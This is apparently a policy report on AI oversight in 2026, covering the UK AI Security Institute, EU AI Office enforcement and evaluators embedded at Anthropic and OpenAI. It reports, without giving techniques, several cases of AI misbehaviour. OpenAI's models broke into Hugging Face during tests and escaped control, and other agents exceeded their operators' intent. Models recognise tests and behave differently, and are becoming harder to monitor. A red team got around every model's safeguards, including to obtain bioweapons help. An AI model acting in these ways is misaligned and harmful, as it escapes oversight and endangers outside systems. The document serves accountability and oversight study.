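Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, and gave it £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly called for slowing the race to build very powerful AI, became its chair in June. He reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. By Hogarth's account, the department employed only one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived.

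At the Bletchley Park summit in November, Sunak made the taskforce a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The whole process took about seven months. The CIA's founders needed nearly three years, largely because rival agencies fought to keep their own intelligence work. Sunak did not need a new law, and few officials had anything to lose because hardly anyone in the British government was testing AI models in 2023.

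Labour kept the institute when it won the 2024 election. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has praised Sunak for founding it. The institute's original department no longer exists. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now works in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and attends Cabinet. These changes do not seem to have interrupted the testing, whereas the US center lost two directors and most of its public reports because of similar upheavals.

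### Exceptional hiring and a direct line to the prime minister

A government that hires at the usual speed and pays the usual salaries will struggle to recruit people whom AI companies also want. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, says that managers who must use anonymous applications and standard interview panels may miss a specialist in a tiny field. He adds that rigid promotion rules frustrate the people they do hire. The institute piloted an exemption called "Class Approvals," which allowed quicker hiring but kept interviews and oversight.

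The institute also pays above the civil service scale. It has advertised senior technical jobs at up to £145,000, about half of which is a special allowance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that companies still pay better.

The AI Security Institute has achieved impressive results for a government office. It lists more than 100 technical staff on its website, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and claims it can "operate like a startup." It has put its funding at £66 million a year, which fits the Associated Press's estimate that the US center gets about one-eighth as much. By December 2025, the UK institute had tested more than 30 frontier models.

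Higher pay and faster hiring did not remove every obstacle. Wallich says security clearance is slow and restrictive, and can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions. Such an expert might know how to get dangerous help out of a model but not what the intelligence agencies know about who wants that help. This is another example of structural secrecy, and it is likely to matter more as the institute does more work on national security.

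The institute has also had unusual access to the prime minister. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned on November 29 that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a committee of senior members of Parliament.

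Few warnings in the earlier cases reached leaders so quickly. The FBI's acting director heard about Zacarias Moussaoui's arrest only after September 11, and Israel's chief of staff learned of Jericho Wall two weeks into the war. But the comparison makes the institute look a little better than it should, because the letter probably did not surprise Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. He also told the committee he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking.

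### Inspect and the lag of open-weight models

In May 2024, the institute released Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, for anyone to use and modify. A tester writes a task as a set of problems, a procedure for working on them, and a rule for scoring the model's answers. The procedure can be a single question or can let the model run commands on a sealed-off computer for hours. Because the parts are separate, a tester can give the same problems to a new model as soon as it arrives and compare its score with older models' scores.

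Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. This gives the British institute influence that it would keep even if companies stopped sharing their models. A shared tool also lets other researchers repeat a test and catch mistakes. But testers with the same tools and problems may miss the same things, much as Aman and Shin Bet did when they looked at the same evidence about Hamas.

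The institute has measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and strip of safeguards, lag behind closed models in hacking ability. It tested leading models of both kinds and found how much earlier a closed model of similar ability had come out. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open models from Chinese companies, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

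When a closed model shows a new and dangerous hacking ability, banks and hospitals have perhaps four to seven months to fix their systems before attackers can download a model with similar abilities. This estimate is rough because it depends on which models and tests the institute compared. Success in a practice environment also doesn't guarantee success against a defended network.

Other results suggest how much can change in that time. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament, cited the institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well above that trend. If both measurements are about right, the best open models can handle tasks roughly 40 to 60 percent as long as the best closed ones can. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December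 2025 had put the doubling time at about eight months, so the institute had to revise its assessment of the threat within half a year.

The same report gave some evidence that companies can improve their safeguards. The institute's red team found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But for two models released six months apart, the team needed ten minutes to find a general method of getting help with biological weapons from the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. That is better evidence of the institute's usefulness than the number of models it has tested, because companies can fix vulnerabilities once they know about them.

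### The change of name in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris, and some critics suspected that the government wanted to please the new Trump administration.

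Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, said he was deeply concerned that the AI Security Institute had dropped bias from its work. He thought the narrower approach would leave many harms to people unaddressed. Hogarth, who by then chaired the AI Security Institute, replied in effect that little had changed, because it had focused on security from the start. Wallich also defends the new name, saying that AI safety had become a national security issue as well as a technical one.

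Both sides have a point. A body with about a hundred specialists cannot study everything, and the FBI's and CIA's experience in the 1990s shows the danger of adding priorities without removing any. The institute also kept more of its social research than the announcement implied. Its study of political persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasiveness made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, while tailoring messages to the individual had a much smaller effect. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

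But the government improved the institute's focus partly by leaving the problem of bias unsolved. It did not give the work on bias to anyone else with similar technical skills. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that many regulators deal with some of the harms of AI but no single body coordinates them. The committee was particularly worried about discrimination.

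### Seventeen days without new models

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's cyber office had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

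The White House said it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a sensible concern if a new model can find unfixed flaws, though Britain is a close ally and British and American testers had examined Kimi K3 together in July. A senior US official also gave a blunter reason, "because they're American companies," and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, had described the administration as choosing which companies could use new models as early as July.

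Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, a model it said was available only to some US organizations. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the September launches were the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access.

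On October 11, *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) called this a sign of a softer attitude to international work on AI safety. The administration did not publicly explain the reversal. The interruption is usually given as 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the institute may have gone without Anthropic's newest models for longer.

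Seventeen days can matter a lot in this work because the institute's deeper examinations take several weeks, and developers now release major models every few months or more often. Once a model is public, the institute can use it like anybody else, but it may not get help from the developer's engineers or a version without safeguards. Any vulnerability it finds after release is already available to attackers.

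Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute relies on the companies' goodwill, which they think is no longer certain. The September episode suggests a somewhat different weakness. Neither company is reported to have fallen out with the institute, but the US government asked them to stop sharing, and it had shown in June that it could shut down Anthropic's models within hours. Araujo and colleagues propose that companies cooperate because they fear harsher rules, but that fear would not protect the institute here, because American companies have more to fear from Washington than from London.

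### Whether a British law would secure access

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. That November, Kyle said a bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an independent public body. Two years later, Britain still had no such law.

Under Zegart's model, we would expect a parliamentary government to act more quickly, but a parliamentary system makes reform easier only if the prime minister wants it. The government's priorities seem to have been the obstacle. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that ministers had focused on AI's benefits for economic growth, and ministers may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the United States.

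People who call for a statutory footing often mean different things. A law could protect the institute's existence and independence, give it a right to test models, or make it a regulator that can forbid releases. The committees that reported in autumn 2026 focused on powers over companies.

The human rights committee's report of September 14 calls for an AI bill and a new regulator with strong sanctions. The regulator would cover the whole supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee argues that developers can now pass legal responsibility to the businesses that use their models, though these businesses are often smaller and less able to see the risks. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on software that claims to read people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer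 MPs and peers*). Such a law would fill much of the gap that the institute's change of name left, but it would not necessarily give the institute access to models.

A second report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, deals directly with access. It lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models, of mandatory incident reporting, of controls on how companies use models internally before release, and of any power to stop a deployment. The committee praises the institute's work but points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when a company and the institute disagree about whether a model is safe. It also wants ministers who answer to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable, so the institute would supply the evidence but not use the powers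 itself.

The letter of November 29 makes the case for more oversight seem urgent, though the passages Burnham read out do not ask for legal powers. In the transcript of the hearing, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham quotes the directors' warning that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. The directors say they remain "highly uncertain" how far it will go. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work well enough on much more capable systems. If companies increasingly use their best models internally to build better ones, a test shortly before public release will come too late to catch some of the danger. An agreement could also cover earlier tests, but only for as long as the companies wanted.

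A British legal right to test models would protect the institute against informal pressure much better than against a determined American government. In September the White House made a request, not an order, so a company with a legal duty to show its models to the British government could have answered that it had no choice. But if the United States had used export controls, as it did in June, an American company would almost certainly have obeyed its own government. It could also have avoided the British duty by releasing the model later in Britain or not at all. The business committee itself notes that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

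A bill could also make the institute slower and developers less cooperative. Araujo and colleagues thought the institute could move fast partly because it did not punish anyone. Testers need a developer's help to get the best performance from a model, and a law can force a company to hand over a model more easily than it can force its engineers to help. A bill would also let companies lobby for delays and appeals, as Terry Moe's theory predicts.

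Legal access might not be enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that access to a model's inner workings and training records does not solve the problem of models that recognize a test and change their behavior. The paper compares six ways of governing AI, including the British institute, and finds more strain where the systems are more capable, but it cannot tell whether the capable systems or weak institutions cause the strain. A law could strengthen a weak institution, but it would help much less with a model that its testers cannot understand.

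The government has so far given the institute more money rather than more powers. On October 24, less than two weeks after the US reversal, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. That is nearly twice its earlier annual budget. The same package set up a laboratory for AI and biological threats, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Taking that much help from two companies could make ministers more reluctant to impose duties on them.

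Burnham has called for developers to report incidents rapidly and for independent experts to check how they manage risks. He wants other countries to agree to these principles during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In Byrne's transcript, he says they should be "the start of a conversation about global guardrails." An international agreement that included the United States would deal with the weakness exposed in September, which a British law can only partly fix. But G20 leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027. By then, at the rate the institute measured, models could handle hacking tasks about five times as long as they can now.

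A narrow law could be passed sooner. It could require developers that sell models in Britain to give the institute access and report serious incidents, and leave penalties to another body. This would preserve most of what makes the institute quick. Companies already do much of this voluntarily, so they would have less reason to fight the law. It would not stop a US export ban, but American officials would then have to issue a formal order, which is harder to do quietly than making a request.

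### Growth, age and new tasks

So far the institute shows few signs of the liability of time. It found that the lag for open models was narrowing, raised its estimate of how fast hacking abilities were growing, and started research on persuasion and criminal misuse. It has also kept its close ties to the top of government. But it is three years old, and the CIA's Counterterrorist Center also looked fresh and flexible at that age.

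AI is also changing faster than any public body can hire. Wallich says that safety staff and spending in public institutions grow more slowly than private research, and that evaluation tends to lag behind companies' use of the models. Longer tasks also take longer to design and run, so the institute will need to automate much more of its work to keep up, which brings its own risks. Narayan's statement to Parliament lists the institute, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the organizations that reported AI agents going beyond what their operators intended. The institute deserves credit for reporting the incident, which shows that expert testers can lose control of what they are testing.

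New tasks may slow the institute down more than its size does. The Treasury wants technical standards, Burnham wants advice for the G20, and Wallich and a colleague have trained more than 400 civil servants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the technical staff and think the institute should stay out of research funding and the use of AI in public services. But they also suggest it help develop the British market for AI testing and set requirements for firms that check the AI used in critical infrastructure. Standards work in particular is slow for good reasons, because many parties have to be consulted and agree. An institute that certifies methods may also become reluctant to abandon them when models learn to get around them.

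The government is also creating new bodies in related fields. Besides the biological laboratory, the October package includes a £70 million center to find weaknesses in critical computer systems and a £60 million cyber defense program. These could take on some of the institute's work, but they could also compete with it for the same few specialists, and they will hold information it needs. In 2023 almost no other body worked in the institute's field, so it avoided the rivalry that shaped the CIA.

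Many of its advantages also depend on particular people and temporary permissions. Leung gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair. In *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised a new prime minister's adviser "in due course," but that person may not come from the institute. A future minister could let the hiring exemption lapse or cut the pay allowance to save money, and neither decision would attract much attention. The institute could decline this way without being closed, much as Israel's devil's advocate unit kept its name while its staff shrank to almost nothing.

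## The European AI Office

The European AI Office can require AI companies to let it examine their models, while the British institute has to ask. Since August 2, 2026, a company that refuses the office access has risked a large fine. The office is part of the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, and began work in 2024 to carry out the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. So far the Commission has publicly used only the mildest of its new powers against the leading AI companies, and the Act may not cover its first big case.

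### Powers since August 2026

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task. Developers had to start following these rules in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It now has four main powers, which WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) calls significant:

1. **Information.** The Commission can demand documents and answers to questions.
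2. **Evaluation.** Under Article 92 of the Act, the office can test a model if the company's answers are not enough to judge whether it is complying, or to investigate a danger serious enough to matter for the EU as a whole. The Commission can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing.
3. **Measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
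4. **Fines.** The maximum is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine a company that intentionally or negligently withholds access or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This power partly offsets the companies' information advantage over the office, an advantage similar to the one Durbin found in intelligence agencies.

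### A directorate of the Commission

The office is a directorate in the Commission's department for digital policy, not an independent agency. It falls under Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for technology. The Commission holds the legal powers and acts through the office.

Being part of the Commission gives the office the backing of a large institution, but it also ties its cases to trade policy. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could bring a similar threat, and the Commission would have to weigh it.

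The office also has to promote European AI. The European Commission lists "Excellence in AI and Robotics" as one of the office's six units, alongside units for compliance and safety. This dual role resembles Zegart's example of the Forest Service, which has to both sell timber and protect land.

In July 2026 the office had 145 staff, but only 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, though it has no law to enforce. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the compliance and safety units needed at least 200 people between them, nearly three times as many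 as they have.

### Forty posts, subject to the budget

The Commission wants to hire about 40 more people for enforcement during 2027. In its notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), it seeks experts in subjects such as model evaluation, hacking and loss of control. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standard multiple-choice test. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years. The Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the EU budget.

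These conditions make it hard to recruit people whom AI companies also want. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written soon after the rules took effect in 2025, reported salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while top technical staff at AI companies can earn millions. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office also faced political pressure to balance staff nationalities, though apparently no formal rule required it. The British institute could hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs, and at least two of the office's staff left for it that year.

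The office has still attracted some strong specialists, including people from Google and the British institute. It has also filled the important post of lead scientific adviser, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026). Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn.

The six-year limit on contracts could become a problem later, because the AI Office will have to replace many of its specialists just as they become experienced. McChrystal's task force, by contrast, benefited from people who kept coming back.

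### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk," whose developers must assess and reduce the dangers they pose. To identify these models early, lawmakers chose to measure the amount of computing used to train them. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The European Commission estimates that such training costs tens of millions of euros.

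A company can estimate whether a planned model will exceed the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a fragment of text) the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is just under the threshold, and about 1.2 × 10^25 to train on 20 trillion, which is over it.

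A computing threshold is easy to apply but can become outdated in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to cross the threshold, and the strictest rules may start to cover models that are no longer unusual. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computing, so a dangerous model may stay below the threshold.

The law allows exceptions. A company whose model is over the threshold can argue that the model's actual abilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Under Article 52, the Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the strict group. But it can do so only after somebody notices what the model can do, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

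### Why computing at the time of use matters

Running a model also takes computing power, which does not count toward the threshold. By a similar rule of thumb, producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the model with 100 billion parameters would use about 10^14 operations for a 500-token answer. If its developer lets it write 50,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning first, it uses about a hundred times as much. It may then solve problems it could not solve before, although its training total is still 9 × 10^24.

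Bengio and colleagues report that this technique has brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science, and that progress increasingly comes from work done after a model's initial training. Some of that work is further training, which should count toward the total because the Act refers to the "cumulative" computing used for training. The computing that users later pay for to run the model does not count. Two models with the same training total can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, and a model can become more capable after release if users give it more time to reason.

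This probably makes little difference for the leading models of 2026, which are almost certainly far above the threshold. It matters more for smaller models that reason at length, especially if anyone can download them. Training totals are still a useful first filter, since Bengio and colleagues also find that more computing in initial training continues to improve models. But the office also has to test models, and it has few people to do so.

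### Changing the rules without a new law

Lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated, so Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary through a delegated act, a rule the Commission writes itself on a point the law has left to it. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The process is much quicker than passing a new law. But in late July 2026, two years after the Act took effect, the threshold was still 10^25, even though AI had changed enormously. By then the EU had passed a separate law amending other parts of the Act. The Commission may have thought the number still worked well enough.

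Work on the code of practice went faster. The Act sets broad duties, and the code gives companies a detailed way to show that they meet them. Independent experts began writing it in autumn 2024 and finished in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to Soares, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign at all. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that it does.

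The EU can revise the code without legislating, which probably makes it the best place for technical detail that will soon be out of date. But signing is voluntary, so some companies might leave if a revision demanded much more. A code that depends on companies' consent will tend to reflect what they already do, much as Moe's theory would predict.

The scientific panel is supposed to notice what the rules miss. It can send the office a "qualified alert" about a model, which may lead the Commission to evaluate the model or put it in the strict group. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on June 1, 2026, only two months before enforcement began (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew. Some come from outside the EU, so the panel gives the office access to experts it could not employ, including Yoshua Bengio.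 According to the Commission's page *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI had disclosed more than two months earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's break-ins were the office's first test. At the end of July, an association of small European technology companies complained that Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack had been "silence." The Commission could not yet fine anyone, but its power to do so began within days.

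On August 24 the office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, the office had been very cooperative until then, and the requests showed that it now expected companies to be prepared. The office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, which could help it learn what a company leaves out of its answers.

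OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the break-ins, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarizes in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Virkkunen said the first requests to the most advanced developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

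By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A formal investigation would therefore begin at least about five months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is a long time at the pace the British institute has measured.

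### Whether the law covers a company's own tests

The Commission may have no case. Article 2 excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. According to Recital 25, part of the Act's preamble, lawmakers wanted to protect scientific freedom and innovation, and the exclusion also covers work on commercial products. Some lawyers think the Act does not apply because both companies' models broke out during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as an open question.

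The AI Act may still cover the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that they could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exclusion for testing ends once a model is on the market, so it may matter whether each model was already on the market when it broke out. Article 2 also does not exempt testing "in real world conditions." The models attacked real systems, but lawmakers seem to have had deliberate real-world trials in mind, and these companies thought they were running simulations.

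The Commission has a better argument about models that companies use internally. Its guidance on general-purpose models treats a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service it sells. The Act could therefore cover some of the internal use that worried the British institute's directors. It is harder to argue that testing what a new model can do is essential to a product or service in this sense.

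On the wording alone, the companies' defense looks strong for an unreleased model and weaker for one already on sale. The exemption made sense when the main danger of a model under test was that it might later become a bad product. It makes less sense now that a model can harm outsiders during the test. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, but it cannot change what the law covers, so only a court or new legislation can settle the matter.

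### Access and delay

When the companies' voluntary documents were not good enough, the Commission could make a demand and fine a company that ignored it, whereas the British institute could only have asked again. This is the strongest evidence so far for legal powers. Virkkunen told Parliament that access to models, where necessary, would become mandatory in the same way. Like the proposed British duty, mandatory access would help a company resist an informal White House request but not a US export ban. The Commission also hasn't publicly forced either company to open a model for testing, so the advantage of legal powers is plausible but unproven.

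The case against the office is that it is slow. Before the office can check whether a company is complying, it must request information, find the answers insufficient and consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board met on November 18 and expects to meet next in early March, although the office can presumably consult it in between. The Commission must then tell the company its legal basis and reasons and set a deadline. The office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the Commission asks for access, and another before the Commission requests any measures. British testers can start as soon as a cooperative company gives them the model.

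Some of the delay is a choice, however, because the Act permits these dialogues but does not require them, and the office can investigate a systemic risk without first finding a company's answers insufficient. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years." She suggested that the office concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, since only about 35 people worked on enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted that by October the Commission was facing criticism in Europe over the pace and staffing of its enforcement.

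Procedure also has advantages. Unlike the US Commerce Department in its June action against Anthropic, the Commission has to give reasons, which a company can challenge in court. This makes arbitrary decisions less likely and helps companies predict what the office will do, but procedure is a poor way to handle an emergency.

Even fast, guaranteed access would leave the office dependent on what companies choose to measure. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several nonprofits and researchers point out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, including how much computing they used. They want the EU to be able to check these claims. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies also decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. An official who receives only the finished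 documents may never learn that someone considered and rejected a further test. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, where they could see more of these decisions being made.

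## Examiners and evaluators who work inside companies

Two American companies have voluntarily begun something similar to Hungary's proposal. In fall 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices and examine unreleased models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared the idea to bank supervision, where government examiners work alongside bank employees. Banks have had resident examiners for decades, and their record shows what examiners can see from inside a company and how often they fail to act on it.

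### The case for being inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding evaluators partly because a test just before release comes too late to catch dangers like the Hugging Face break-in. Many dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors everything its models do, and testing the finished model can't check those procedures.

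Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, hopes to do this work and so has an interest in the argument. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, published a similar warning in January 2025, a year and a half before OpenAI's models got out.

An evaluator who works on site at an AI company can follow a model through training, read internal records and ask engineers what worries them. This could reduce the company's information advantage over the public bodies that oversee it.

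### METR at Anthropic

In September, Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started doing this with METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

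These terms are a clear improvement on METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the earlier terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, but the reviewers had only the company's internal report to work from.

METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not seem to need their money. But it uses a large amount of free computing on the companies' models, which would be expensive to replace.

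METR published its first results on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, starting before the public announcement. They conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

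METR also found a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written privately. In August, the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator who saw only the public report would have had much less reason to question the company's claim.

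The public still has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI development would make the problem worse, but it is hard to call redactions narrow when they cover most of the best evidence. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, including the unwelcome ones, and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

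### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of employee-like access on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI named four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but their access is considerably narrower than he promised.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine its controls. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior.

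Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who takes part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

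That last restriction undercuts much of the reason for embedding, because outsiders cannot otherwise examine unreleased models. But a complete version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has had authority to delay releases since 2024. The committee will therefore know what Transluce found, though outsiders will not be able to tell whether it responded.

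Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticized the arrangements in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that the company expected to deepen these relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like." Transluce and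 OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the terms may change.

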